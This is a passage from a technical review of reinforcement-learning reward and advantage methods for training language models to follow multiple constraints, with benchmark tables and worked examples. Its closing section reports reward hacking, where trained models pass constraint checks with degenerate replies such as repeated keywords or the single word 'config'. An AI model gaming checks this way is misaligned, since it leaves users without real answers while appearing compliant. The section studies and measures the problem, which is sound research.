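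In Liu and colleagues' tests, GDPO beat GRPO applied to the summed rewards. They trained a 1.5B model to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for correct format. Over five runs, average accuracy was 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and the share of correctly formatted outputs was 80.7% with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. For a 3B model, the differences were 1.7 points in accuracy and 0.6 points in format. But the correctness reward ran from −3 to 3 and the format reward from 0 to 1, so correctness could easily dominate the plain sum. Constraint results all have the same scale, so they avoid much of the problem that GDPO solved here.

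The mathematics experiments with GDPO are closer to instruction following because both rewards were 0 or 1, one for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens (word pieces). Across three models and five benchmarks, GDPO produced fewer overlong answers in all 15 comparisons and higher accuracy in 10. The weights can explain why fewer answers were overlong. If 15 of 16 answers are short enough, the overlong one gets a standardized length result of −3.9.

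Liu and colleagues also found that lowering the weight of the length reward to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how many answers exceeded the length limit, because length was much easier to learn than mathematics. Giving length credit only to correct answers worked better. It raised a 7B model's accuracy on the AIME competition problems from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. This method is the sequential rule above with $\gamma = 0$ and correctness as the first step.

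The only evidence on instruction following comes from Yamashita and colleagues, who used GDPO as a baseline for their method. GDPO scored about the same as the pass-rate reward on IFM5 (56.8% against 57.1%) and MulDimIF (88.6% against 89.1%), as expected if the weights hardly differ.

### Limiting how far one constraint can make up for another

GDPO still averages, so a response can make up for a failed constraint by doing well on others. Montero and colleagues, who named this problem constraint neglect, replace the average with a soft minimum. Their method, RVPO, uses the same standardized results $z_{ik}$ and a "risk coefficient" $c$:

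$$A_i = -\frac{1}{c}\ln\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} e^{-c\,z_{ik}}\right)$$

This is close to GDPO's average when $c$ is near 0 and approaches the response's lowest standardized result as $c$ grows. For small $c$, it is close to the mean minus $c/2$ times the variance of the response's results, so if two responses have the same mean, the one whose results vary more scores lower.

High results on some constraints can still partly offset a low one, but the score can't exceed the lowest result by more than $\ln(n)/c$. With ten constraints, this limit is 4.6 when $c$ is 0.5 and 1.15 when $c$ is 2. Montero and colleagues raised $c$ from 0.5 to 2 during their medical training runs, which lowered the limit.

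With $c = 2$, the three drafts score −0.19, −0.98 and −0.52. If they made up the whole batch, the final advantages would be +1.15, −1.29 and +0.14. Draft 2 is the only one with the rare keyword, but it does worse than under the pass rate because its lowest result is for the word limit, which both other drafts meet. A response that fails a constraint gets a standardized result of $-\sqrt{p_k/(1-p_k)}$. In a group of eight, that is −2.65 if the other seven responses all meet the constraint, but −0.38 if just one does. With yes-or-no results, the soft minimum therefore penalizes a response most for failing constraints that the model usually meets. A constraint that no response meets has no effect on the ranking.

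Montero and colleagues' measurements are consistent with this. In their 3B runs, the criterion that was reliably the weakest got 1.009 times an equal share of the weight under RVPO and 0.922 times under a strict minimum. Any improvement from RVPO therefore did not come from giving that criterion extra weight.

They also tested a version that subtracts the variance directly, which can lower a draft's score for meeting a constraint. With a penalty of 1.0 times the variance, one of the settings they used, a fourth draft that meets none of the three constraints would score −0.76, while Draft 2, which meets one, would score −1.39. Draft 2 scores lower because its one success makes its results more uneven. The soft minimum avoids this because its score rises whenever any single result rises.

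The main experiment trained Qwen2.5 models on medical rubrics, with five runs for each method and model size. The table shows HealthBench scores in percent for each run's best checkpoint and at the end of training.

| Method | 3B, best | 3B, end | 7B, best | 7B, end | 14B, best | 14B, end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weighted pass rate with GRPO | 17.9 | 6.4 | 21.3 | 3.5 | 23.2 | 3.9 |
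| One overall score with GRPO | 16.7 | 7.2 | 19.6 | 16.0 | 24.2 | 14.3 |
| GDPO | 17.8 | 11.1 | 19.2 | 2.2 | 20.7 | 4.2 |
| Strict minimum | 18.0 | 13.6 | 19.0 | 4.1 | 24.3 | 15.7 |
| Mean minus variance | 17.2 | 2.3 | 21.5 | 16.0 | 22.2 | 15.3 |
| RVPO (soft minimum) | 18.0 | 15.4 | 21.4 | 15.2 | 25.4 | 21.7 |

At the best checkpoint, RVPO leads the weighted pass rate by 0.1 points for the two smaller models and by 2.2 for the largest. By the end of training, the gap grows to between 9 and 18 points because most of the other models deteriorated. Most of RVPO's benefit would therefore disappear for a developer who tests regularly and stops training before the model deteriorates.

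Part of the gap between RVPO and GDPO may also come from how the researchers applied the rubric's weights. They multiplied each yes-or-no result by its weight before standardizing it. Standardizing cancels the weight, so an essential criterion counts no more than an optional one. In single runs with the 7B model, GDPO ended at 2.6% with the weights applied before standardization and at 21.3% with them applied after, slightly above RVPO's 20.4%.

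RVPO's results also depend heavily on $c$. In single 7B runs, raising $c$ from 0.5 to 2 gave a final score of 20.4%, while raising it from 1 to 2 gave 0%. Montero and colleagues chose the schedule using the same medical benchmark on which they report results.

Judging errors are another risk, since a soft minimum gives the most weight to low results, including wrong ones. When Montero and colleagues randomly reversed half of the verdicts on one criterion, that criterion's weight rose to 1.19 times an equal share under RVPO and 2.10 times under the strict minimum. They found no detectable harm to the trained model, but they tested only random errors. In their tool-calling experiments, RVPO learned the required format faster than GDPO but ended about as accurate. They did not test RVPO on IFEval or CFBench.

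### Keeping the pass rate but changing the advantage

Salmani-Zarchi and colleagues' method, MDP-GRPO, keeps the pass rate as the reward. To correct the three failures they identified in GRPO's normalization, it changes the steps before and after the reward.

The first change is to sample each group at several temperatures, such as 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0 for a group of four. Temperature controls how random the model's word choices are, so varying it makes identical rewards within a group less likely.

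The second is a fixed anchor. Besides the usual advantage $z_i$, the method computes how far the reward $r_i$ is from the result of flipping a coin for each of the $n$ constraints. A coin would meet half of them on average, with a standard deviation of $1/(2\sqrt{n})$, so the distance in standard deviations is:

$$\delta_i = 2\sqrt{n}\,(r_i - 0.5)$$

The third change limits both numbers and makes negative ones count for more, an idea borrowed from prospect theory, a psychological account of why people feel losses more than gains:

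$$f(v) = \begin{cases} 1.25\tanh(0.8v) & v \ge 0 \\ 2\tanh(0.8v) & v < 0 \end{cases} \qquad\qquad A_i = 0.8\,f(z_i) + 0.2\,f(\delta_i)$$

Advantages now stay between −2 and 1.25. The three drafts get +0.92, −0.99 and −0.99. Drafts 2 and 3 are still tied because both parts of the formula depend only on the pass rate.

The anchor restores a signal when all rewards in a group are equal, but the signal is not very informative. If four responses each meet three of five constraints, each gets an advantage of +0.09 because it meets more than half of them. Training then makes all four slightly more likely, including their mistakes. The anchor also only partly corrects mean-centering blindness. The advantage of a response that meets four of five constraints in a good group goes from −1 to −0.86, and that of a response that meets a single constraint in a bad group goes from +1 to +0.35, so the worse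 response still gets the higher advantage.

Salmani-Zarchi and colleagues tried a more demanding anchor, set halfway between the group's mean and a perfect score. The model drifted far from its starting point and received less reward than with plain GRPO.

Two small models were trained on 3,000 prompts, each with one to six hard constraints, with a group size of eight. The table shows the share of requests for which every constraint was satisfied.

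| Method | Gemma-2-2B: IFEval | Gemma-2-2B: own test | Gemma-2-2B: FollowBench | Llama-3.2-3B: IFEval | Llama-3.2-3B: own test | Llama-3.2-3B: FollowBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 45.1 | 18.8 | 52.9 | 46.8 | 20.8 | 59.8 |
| GRPO | 62.4 | 29.0 | 53.2 | 58.5 | 24.8 | 58.9 |
| Temperatures only | 63.7 | 29.6 | 53.7 | 59.1 | 24.6 | 59.9 |
| Anchor only | 64.7 | 32.6 | 56.1 | 62.5 | 24.9 | 58.9 |
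| Shaping only | 65.8 | 30.6 | 56.1 | 61.3 | 23.6 | 57.6 |
| Anchor and shaping | 64.3 | 33.4 | 59.7 | 60.4 | 25.4 | 59.2 |
| All three (MDP-GRPO) | 64.1 | 32.8 | 57.4 | 59.8 | 25.2 | 59.1 |

The paper's abstract reports an improvement of up to 5.0% in strict constraint satisfaction on Llama-3.2-3B, but the largest strict gain over GRPO in the detailed results for this model is 4.0 points, on IFEval with the anchor alone. The full method gains 1.3 points on IFEval, or 2.0 with groups of four. The 5.0% may refer to single constraints, where the full method raised the IFEval score from 66.1% to 71.3%.

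The benefit of mixed temperatures depends on the group size and the other changes. With eight responses, mixed temperatures alone beat plain GRPO on five of the six scores, by 0.5 to 1.3 points, but adding them to the anchor and shaping lowered all six. With four responses, adding them to the anchor and shaping raised all six, by 0.1 to 1.9 points. Larger groups already vary more, so once the anchor and shaping are in place, the extra variety may not outweigh the drawbacks of sampling some responses at unusual temperatures. In groups of eight, the full method beats GRPO by an average of 3.2 points for Gemma and 0.6 for Llama. Salmani-Zarchi and colleagues don't report how much results vary between training runs, so the Llama result could easily be chance.

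## Learning from partly successful responses

All the rules above reduce the constraint results to one number before training uses them, and that number doesn't record which constraints a response missed. Other methods keep that information by changing the instruction, restricting which responses they compare, or working out which words each constraint affects.

### Rewriting the instruction to fit the response

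Hindsight instruction Replay (HiR), a method from Zhang, Yao and colleagues, adapts an idea from robot learning. A robot that pushes an object to the wrong spot has still shown how to reach that spot, so training can count the attempt as a success at reaching it. HiR treats the instruction as the goal. If a response misses some constraints, HiR deletes them from the instruction and gives the response full reward under the shorter version. The table applies this to the three drafts of the water announcement.

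| | Results | Reward, original instruction | Constraints left after rewriting | Reward, rewritten instruction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Draft 1 | (1,1,0) | 0 | under 60 words, three bullets | 1 |
| Draft 2 | (0,0,1) | 0 | "plumber" | 1 |
| Draft 3 | (1,0,0) | 0 | under 60 words | 1 |

For each instruction, the model writes six responses, and each gets an all-pass reward. HiR then selects two failed responses, rewrites their instructions and adds the new pairs to the batch. The original pairs stay in the batch with their reward of 0. If at least two responses fail, training uses eight examples per instruction but the model generates only six responses.

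HiR selects the failures with the highest score $F$:

$$F(y) = H(y) + \lambda \cdot \frac{\text{constraints satisfied}}{n} \qquad\qquad \lambda = 2 \times 1.05^{s}$$

Here $H$ is the response's entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model was about each word, and $s$ is the training step. The aim is to replay varied responses early in training and responses that satisfy nearly all the constraints later. As written, the formula sums $H$ over all the words, so it favors long responses, and $H$ easily outweighs the other term at first. But $\lambda$ doubles about every 14 steps and passes 260 by step 100, after which the share of satisfied constraints largely determines which responses are replayed. HiR would then replay Draft 1. Drafts 2 and 3 would tie on the share of constraints satisfied, as they do under the pass-rate reward, so HiR might leave out the only draft with the keyword.

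GRPO compares rewards within a group of responses, so giving each response its own instruction would be awkward. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which applies the same idea to robot control, gives every response in a group the same new instruction, because rewards earned under different instructions would not be comparable. HiR instead uses a version of Reinforce++, which compares rewards across the whole batch. This avoids the need for a shared instruction, but success on an easy rewritten instruction then counts as much as success on a hard original one.

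The table compares HiR with the pass-rate baseline and with a version that replays randomly chosen responses. The last three columns show averages over all seven benchmarks.

| Model | IFEval: pass-rate | IFEval: random replay | IFEval: HiR | CFBench: pass-rate | CFBench: random replay | CFBench: HiR | Mean: pass-rate | Mean: random replay | Mean: HiR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
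| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 79.1 | 79.9 | 83.6 | 38.9 | 40.1 | 41.8 | 51.4 | 53.2 | 55.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 77.3 | 79.5 | 81.0 | 60.8 | 63.3 | 64.2 | 58.3 | 60.9 | 61.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 85.8 | 85.2 | 86.3 | 68.5 | 72.5 | 73.2 | 66.6 | 68.0 | 69.0 |

HiR beat the pass-rate reward in all 21 comparisons, by 3.2 points on average. The choice between the two plain rewards had changed the same models' scores by only 0.7 points. Replaying randomly chosen failures accounts for most of HiR's gain (1.9 points), and selecting which failures to replay adds the other 1.3, although random replay did better on one benchmark, FollowBench, for Qwen2.5-7B (66.2 against 65.1). Each model again had only one training run per method, but luck is a less likely explanation for gaps this large.

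### Could replay teach a model to ignore constraints?

HiR rewards Draft 1 for an announcement without "plumber". This could teach the model to leave the word out even when a user asks for it to be included.

The rewritten instruction doesn't mention the keyword, so the model isn't directly rewarded for ignoring a request. The two earlier "hard only" experiments also suggest that deleting constraints from the instructions does less harm than keeping them without rewarding the model for following them.

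Zhang, Yao and colleagues also point out that HiR trains on the same response under both instructions. Let $q$ be the original instruction, $q'$ the rewritten one and $y^r$ the replayed response. They rearrange the training objective, leaving out clipping, and show that it contains this term, with positive $\alpha_2$ and $\beta_2$:

$$\alpha_2\,\pi_\theta(y^r \mid q') - \beta_2\,\pi_\theta(y^r \mid q)$$

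This comparison is called an instruction-level preference. Training makes Draft 1 more likely when the request has only the length and bullet constraints, and less likely when it also asks for the word "plumber". The two prompts differ only in the keyword constraint, so a model can increase this term of the objective by making the probability of Draft 1 depend on that constraint.

This answers only part of the worry, because the rearrangement shows which way each half pushes but not that the model learns to tell the prompts apart. The prompts share most of their words, so making Draft 1 more likely under one probably makes it more likely under the other too. Suppose a fifth of the original responses succeed. With two replays for every six originals, the mean reward in the batch is 0.4, and the advantages are +1.22 for Draft 1 under the rewritten instruction and −0.82 under the original. If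 the model treated the two prompts alike, the net effect would be to make Draft 1 more likely, which is the feared neglect. If all examples count equally, the push toward Draft 1 outweighs the push away from it whenever fewer than a third of the original responses succeed, which is when replay is most needed.

The benchmark results suggest that the model learns the difference. A response passes only if it meets every constraint, so the scores should have fallen if the model had often neglected constraints, but they rose. However, no run kept the replays and dropped the original failures, so the experiments can't show whether the preference term is responsible.

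Replay has two other weaknesses. If no response ever satisfies a constraint, HiR deletes that constraint from every rewritten instruction, so replay never provides a rewarded example of it. False passes also do more damage in replay than under the all-pass reward. At the 45% false-pass rate used earlier, a response that violates three constraints rarely gets the all-pass reward, but the judge marks at least one of the three as satisfied 83% of the time. HiR would then leave that constraint in the rewritten instruction, and replay would reward the model for violating it.

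### Learning only from clear improvements

POLPO (Partial-Order Likelihood Policy Optimization) keeps the instruction unchanged and excludes doubtful comparisons. Yamashita and colleagues train on a pair of responses only if one meets every constraint the other meets and at least one more. Among the drafts, only the preference for Draft 1 over Draft 3 qualifies.

The method gives each response a score, as DPO does, based on how much more likely the response has become since training began:

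$$s_i = \beta \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x)} \qquad\qquad w_i = e^{s_i}$$

Here $x$ is the instruction, $\pi_\theta$ is the current model, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed copy of the starting model. Plackett–Luce, a standard statistical model, turns the weights $w_i$ into probabilities of rankings. It picks the top response with probability proportional to its weight, then picks the next in the same way from those left, and so on. POLPO adds up the probabilities of all the rankings that agree with the known comparisons and trains $\pi_\theta$ to raise the total.

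Three of the six possible rankings put Draft 1 above Draft 3. At the start of training, all the weights are 1. The last column shows the probabilities if the weight of Draft 1 rises to 2.

| Ranking, best to worst | Weights 1, 1, 1 | Weights 2, 1, 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Draft 1, Draft 2, Draft 3 | 1/6 | 2/4 × 1/2 = 1/4 |
| Draft 1, Draft 3, Draft 2 | 1/6 | 2/4 × 1/2 = 1/4 |
| Draft 2, Draft 1, Draft 3 | 1/6 | 1/4 × 2/3 = 1/6 |
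| **Total** | 1/2 | 2/3 |

Both totals equal $w_1/(w_1+w_3)$, so the weight of Draft 2 cancels out. At the start, the derivative of the log of the total is +1/2 with respect to the score of Draft 1, −1/2 for Draft 3 and 0 for Draft 2. POLPO therefore doesn't directly raise or lower the score of Draft 2, the draft with the keyword, whereas the pass-rate reward lowers it. The probability of Draft 2 can still change, because the model uses the same parameters for every response.

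When there is more than one comparison, the method computes the probability that all of them hold together. For example, if one response meets all the constraints and two others meet none, the successful response must come first, which has probability 1/3 if all three responses have equal weights. Multiplying the two pairwise probabilities would give 1/4. DPO-Pareto, a rival method, is simpler and averages an ordinary DPO loss over all the dominance pairs. GraphDPO compares each response with all those it dominates and averages the results.

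The table shows the share of test prompts for which the model satisfied every constraint, as a mean and standard deviation over three runs. All methods started from the same 4B model and sampled 16 responses per prompt.

| Method | IFM5 | MulDimIF |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO, all-pass | 56.4 ± 0.8 | 88.3 ± 0.2 |
| GRPO, pass-rate | 57.1 ± 1.7 | 89.1 ± 1.0 |
| GraphDPO | 59.6 ± 2.2 | 89.7 ± 0.8 |
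| DPO-Pareto | 61.0 ± 0.6 | 89.0 ± 0.4 |
| POLPO | 61.3 ± 0.2 | 90.1 ± 0.7 |

On IFM5, POLPO beat the all-pass reward by 4.9 points, with a rough 95% interval of 3 to 7. It beat the pass-rate reward by 4.2 points, but the pass-rate runs varied more, so the interval is wider, about 0 to 8. DPO-Pareto came within 0.3 points of POLPO, so the joint ranking calculation added almost nothing there. On MulDimIF, POLPO led GraphDPO by 0.4 points and the pass-rate reward by 1.0 points, and chance could explain both leads.

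It is less clear that the gain on IFM5 comes from dropping doubtful comparisons. Only about 9% of the starting model's IFM5 response groups contained two responses with different results where neither dominated the other. In the rest, the pass-rate reward and dominance put the responses in the same order. If dropping doubtful comparisons explained the gain, POLPO should have helped more on MulDimIF, where the share was 31%, but it removed about a tenth of the pass-rate model's failures on each test. POLPO also led the pass-rate reward by 2.0 points on IFM5 prompts with a single constraint, where there are no doubtful comparisons.

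The form of the update may matter more than the choice of comparisons. POLPO, DPO-Pareto and GraphDPO all add up log probabilities over a response, so long responses get larger updates, while GRPO averages over each response's tokens. Yamashita and colleagues tested dominance and the ranking likelihood separately on the short programming problems of MBPP. A 0.6B model solved 44.7% of the problems when trained with POLPO, 42.0% with a version that ranked responses by pass rate, and 40.5% with GRPO using coefficients based on dominance. They conclude that the gain needs both.

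That last comparison is harder to interpret than it looks. The GRPO version used the coefficients that POLPO has when all weights are equal. With $\beta$ at 0.001, a response has to become about $e^{100}$ times as likely before its weight rises by 10%, so POLPO's own coefficients probably stayed close to these for much of training. The main remaining differences between the methods are their treatment of length and their learning rates, with POLPO's 2.5 times as high.

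POLPO gets no training signal from a group in which no response dominates another. Yamashita and colleagues name this as its limitation, but groups whose responses had different results without any dominating another made up at most 1.3% of those they sampled. Groups with identical results are far more common. After training on IFM5, every response satisfied every constraint in 56.5% of groups, and 14.0% gave POLPO a signal. In nearly all of the remaining 29.5%, every response failed the same constraints, and no method that only compares constraint results within a group can learn from those groups.

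### Adding constraints one at a time

A developer can also make success more common by starting with shorter instructions. Ren and colleagues add constraints one at a time to get training data for their classifier, and they also train the main model on each resulting version. For the water announcement, the first version would have only the word limit and the fifth would have all five constraints. Their training set has between 2,619 and 2,806 instructions for each number of constraints, about 13,600 in total.

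They still average the scores within each version, so this is a constraint-level reward. But when a version has only one constraint, the average is just that constraint's result, so it is clear what the model got wrong. HiR also trains on shortened instructions, but it selects the constraints to keep based on what the response achieved, whereas here the order is fixed in advance. The word limit would appear in all five versions and the ten-year-old reader only in the last, so the model gets the least practice on the constraint added last.

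To test the method, Ren and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on the full instructions alone:

| Training | IFEval (loose) | CFBench | FollowBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 61.7 | 36.0 | 41.7 |
| Full instructions only | 67.7 | 40.0 | 45.5 |
| One to five constraints | 71.7 | 42.0 | 49.1 |

The shorter versions account for 4.0 of the 10.0 points gained on IFEval and 2.0 of the 6.0 gained on CFBench. Ren and colleagues attribute the drop in scores without them to sparser rewards. That explanation fits an all-pass reward better than it fits their own reward, which rarely gives every response in a group the same score.

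Other differences could also contribute. If the run without the shorter versions kept only the five-constraint instructions, it had about a fifth as many instructions to learn from. IFEval prompts have one to three constraints, so they resemble the shorter versions more than the five-constraint instructions. No run used the same instructions in shuffled order, which would show whether the gradual increase in constraints matters or a mixture of lengths is enough.

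### Credit for individual tokens

GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage. In Draft 2, the word "plumber" satisfies a constraint and the fourth bullet violates one, but training makes both more likely or both less likely.

*Counterfactual Constraint-Conditioned On-Policy Distillation for Multi-Constraint Instruction Following* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a second model to tell them apart. It builds on distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher. The student writes a response, and the teacher calculates how likely it would have been to write each token. A token's reward is positive if the teacher assigns it a higher probability than the student did, and negative if the teacher assigns it a lower one.

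Their addition is to delete one constraint at a time from the instruction and have the teacher score the same response again. Let $C$ be the full set of constraints and $P_T$ the teacher's probability for token $y_t$, given the task and the tokens before it. The effect of constraint $c_i$ on that token is:

$$\delta_i(t) = \ln P_T(y_t \mid C) - \ln P_T(y_t \mid C \setminus \{c_i\})$$

A positive value means that the constraint makes the teacher more likely to write the token. Suppose the teacher gives these probabilities for tokens in Draft 2, and the word limit has no effect on them:

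| Token | Full instruction | Without the bullet constraint | Without the keyword constraint | Sum of effects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "plumber" | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.15 | +1.39 |
| marker of the fourth bullet | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.05 | −2.08 |
| "Tuesday" | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |

Zheng and colleagues add up the effects, limit the sum to between −5 and 5, and add twice the result to the ordinary distillation reward:

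$$r_t = \ln\frac{P_T(y_t \mid C)}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid C)} + 2\,\mathrm{clip}\Big(\sum_i \delta_i(t),\,-5,\,5\Big)$$

If the student gave the fourth bullet a probability of 0.30, ordinary distillation would give its marker a reward of −1.79, and the extra term would lower it to −5.95. The sum no longer shows which constraint was responsible, and opposite effects on the same token can cancel, but the reward still applies to the right place in the text.

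Omissions are harder to locate. Draft 1 lacks the required word "plumber", so the teacher has no token to score for it. The omission has to affect the scores of other tokens instead. For example, the teacher should assign a lower probability to ending the response while the word is missing. Word limits pose a similar problem because no single token breaks the limit until the text is already too long.

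Before distillation, the researchers trained the teachers with the all-pass reward on the data from the HiR experiments. They used a 7B teacher for a 1.5B student and a 4B teacher for a 4B student. The means cover seven benchmarks.

| Training | 1.5B: MulDimIF | 1.5B: mean | 4B: MulDimIF | 4B: mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 23.6 | 32.3 | 56.9 | 59.4 |
| GRPO, all-pass | 36.0 | 37.5 | 74.3 | 62.8 |
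| GRPO, pass-rate | 49.0 | 41.7 | 73.1 | 62.4 |
| Ordinary distillation | 69.5 | 47.6 | 74.0 | 61.9 |
| Deleting all constraints at once | 71.0 | 50.5 | – | – |
| Deleting one constraint at a time | 72.9 | 51.4 | 76.2 | 64.3 |
| Teacher | 70.1 | 57.8 | 74.3 | 62.8 |

The 1.5B student scored 2.8 points higher than its much larger teacher on MulDimIF but was 6.4 points behind on average. Most of its improvement came from distillation itself, which raised its MulDimIF score from 23.6 to 69.5, and the extra term added 3.4 points.

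Only part of that gain depends on treating constraints separately. Deleting all the constraints at once takes two teacher passes and shows only their combined effect on a token, but it still gave 2.9 of the 3.8 points that the full method added to the seven-benchmark mean, and 1.5 of the 3.4 points it added on MulDimIF. The two versions would give the same sum if each constraint affected the teacher independently, but on about 15,000 training examples, the sums had opposite signs for 32% of tokens.

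Zheng and colleagues chose the settings for the extra term using IFEval, IFBench and MulDimIF, so the MulDimIF scores may be slightly inflated. On the four benchmarks they didn't use for this, the gain over ordinary distillation was 3.1 points for the 1.5B student and 1.4 for the 4B student.

They also added training instructions with fewer constraints to ordinary distillation, similar to the incremental levels of Ren and colleagues. This raised the 1.5B student's mean score by at most 0.6 points. Distillation already gives every token its own reward, so adding instructions with fewer constraints may help mainly when the model gets one score per response.

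Other methods assign checkers' results to tokens. *Rubrics to Tokens* trains a separate model to predict which tokens matter for each criterion. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, several of whom also worked on *Rubrics to Tokens*, it averaged 37.7 with the 1.5B model, four points below the plain pass-rate reward, and 62.5 with the 4B model, about the same as the plain rewards. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) uses the model being trained to find a separate set of relevant tokens for each constraint. It improved on GDPO, but the gain disappeared when the researchers shuffled the token weights within each response, so here the benefit does seem to come from crediting the right tokens.

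### What each method needs

| Method | Responses written per instruction | Constraint results | Additional requirements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HiR | 6, with two failures reused | separate | constraints that can be deleted from the instruction |
| POLPO | 16 | separate | probabilities from a fixed copy of the starting model |
| Incremental levels | 5 for each version | averaged | up to five versions of each instruction |
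| Token-level distillation | 8 | none during distillation | a trained teacher and one teacher pass per constraint, plus one |

HiR is the easiest to add to a training setup that already checks constraints separately. POLPO's loss adds at most 0.12% to the time of an update in the instruction-following settings. POLPO mainly requires a group of responses varied enough to contain a clear improvement.

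Distillation needs a teacher whose token probabilities are available, which rules out models that return only text. With 7.25 constraints per instruction, the teacher has to process each response about eight times. For the 1.5B student, each step took 4.6 times as much computation as ordinary distillation, but the student reached the same MulDimIF score with about 30% of the total computation because it needed far fewer steps. These figures exclude the computation for training the teacher, and that training used checkers. Using the 4B student's own starting weights as the teacher avoids this extra training and needs no checkers. It raised the mean score from 59.4 to 61.9, compared with 62.8 for the all-pass reward.

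Deleting constraints, as HiR and the distillation method do, works for a list such as the building manager's. Deletion is harder when constraints depend on each other. Removing "use three bullet points" from a request that also includes "start each bullet with a verb" leaves an instruction that no longer makes sense.

No study has tested these methods against one another, but HiR and the distillation method can be compared roughly. Both groups trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on the same instructions and tested it on IFEval, IFBench and MulDimIF, which use programs to check responses. HiR scored 86.3, 40.5 and 80.6, and the distillation method scored 86.1, 37.6 and 76.2. HiR's all-pass baseline also scored higher than the distillation method's, so much of HiR's lead probably comes from the training setup. HiR improved on its own baseline by an average of 3.3 points across the three benchmarks,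 and the distillation method improved on its own by 3.2.

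## What the trained models do beyond the checked constraints

Most of the scores so far come from benchmarks that check the same kinds of constraint as the training did. They don't show whether a model can follow unfamiliar constraints, or whether a response that passes every check is a good answer.

### IFBench: constraints the models did not practice

*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFBench to test models on unfamiliar constraints. It combines real users' requests with 58 new types of hard constraint, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. IFEval had become too easy by then, and some 2-billion-parameter models scored above 80% on it. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on IFBench.

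Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models overfit to IFEval's 25 types of constraint. The gap between the two benchmarks doesn't prove this, because IFBench's constraints are also harder. In a better test, they kept the types of constraint the same and changed only the numbers. For example, they trained models to follow sentence limits from 20 to 40 and tested them on limits from 1 to 20. These models scored consistently lower than models trained on the test range, so part of what a model learns is tied to the numbers in its training data. Training on a wider range that included the test values worked as well as training on the test range, and often better.

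Newer models do much better on IFBench. In November 2026, xAI's Grok 4.3 had the top score, 83.3%, on Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark*, an independent leaderboard. The ranking doesn't follow general ability. In May, Ai2 (2026), the institute that created IFBench, reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 had the same score on Artificial Analysis' overall index. But on IFBench, Gemini scored 77.1%, while Opus and two other Claude models scored between 54.3% and 58.6%.

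### Training on several constraints at once

Pyatkin and colleagues call their training method IF-RLVR. They add up to six constraints to an ordinary request, check each one with a program, and add up the results:

$$R = \sum_{k=1}^{n} r_k\,m_k\,w_k$$

Here $m_k$ is a multiplier and $w_k$ a weight for constraint $k$. If neither varies between constraints, the reward works like the pass rate under GRPO, so IF-RLVR is a constraint-level method. Pyatkin and colleagues did not compare it with an all-pass reward.

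Models trained with up to five or six constraints per prompt scored better than models trained with up to three, even though IFEval prompts have at most three constraints and IFBench prompts at most two. Zeng and colleagues found that extra constraints brought little or no benefit, but they used the all-pass reward, which becomes sparser with each added constraint. The two groups also used different data, so the reward may not fully explain why their results differ.

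The table shows how IF-RLVR changed Tülu 3 8B, an open model already trained with supervised training and DPO. AlpacaEval 2 tests how models handle everyday requests and does not test constraints.

| Training | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before IF-RLVR | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| IF-RLVR | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| IF-RLVR with a preference reward model | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

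IF-RLVR improved the model on both familiar and unfamiliar constraints, but its AlpacaEval score fell by more than a third. Its score on grade-school math hardly changed (84.3 to 83.2), so the AlpacaEval drop was not simply a general loss of capability.

### Passing the checks without answering

In one of Pyatkin and colleagues' examples, the prompt asks how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximize profit, and requires at least 972 words, several keywords and at least six highlighted passages. The trained model's response repeats the keywords in bold over and over and never mentions flowers or prices.

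To measure this kind of failure, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, scored IFBench responses in two ways. Constraint satisfaction is the share of prompts whose responses pass every programmatic constraint check under loose scoring. Response quality is a rating from 1 to 10 of how well the response answers the request with its constraints removed. To compare leading models, they averaged the ratings of three judges (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro).

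Models that satisfied more constraints tended to give worse answers. Every model that Yoon and colleagues tested both with and without constraints answered the plain requests well, but adding constraints lowered the ratings, most of all for the models with the highest constraint satisfaction. For one request without constraints, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote an explanation that was rated 9.33. When the request also required exactly five numbers, its whole response was "No. 0 1 2 3 4," which passed the check but was rated 2.

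Some loss of quality is unavoidable, because a constraint such as using every word only once would hurt anyone's answer. The models also differ in many other ways, so the correlation across them can't establish that rewarding constraints made the answers worse. A comparison within the open OLMo 3 family is a little stronger. In all three pairs of checkpoints, the model satisfied more constraints but gave worse answers after reinforcement learning, though that training also covered other tasks.

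Yoon and colleagues' own training runs provide better evidence of causation. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, each with and without thinking, and Tülu 3 8B on prompts with one to five hard constraints, using the pass-rate reward. On average, constraint satisfaction rose from 27.0% to 44.9% and response quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96, with quality falling in all five cases.

Quality fell by an average of 1.26 points even on prompts whose constraints the model satisfied both before and after training. One of these prompts asked for an explanation of some code without using any word more than five times. Before training, the model gave a sensible explanation that passed the check and scored 7 for quality. After training, it responded with the single word "config", which also passed but scored 1. A likely reason is that a very short response is the safest way to avoid repeating a word. If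 full explanations pass most of the time and one-word responses always pass, training favors the one-word responses.

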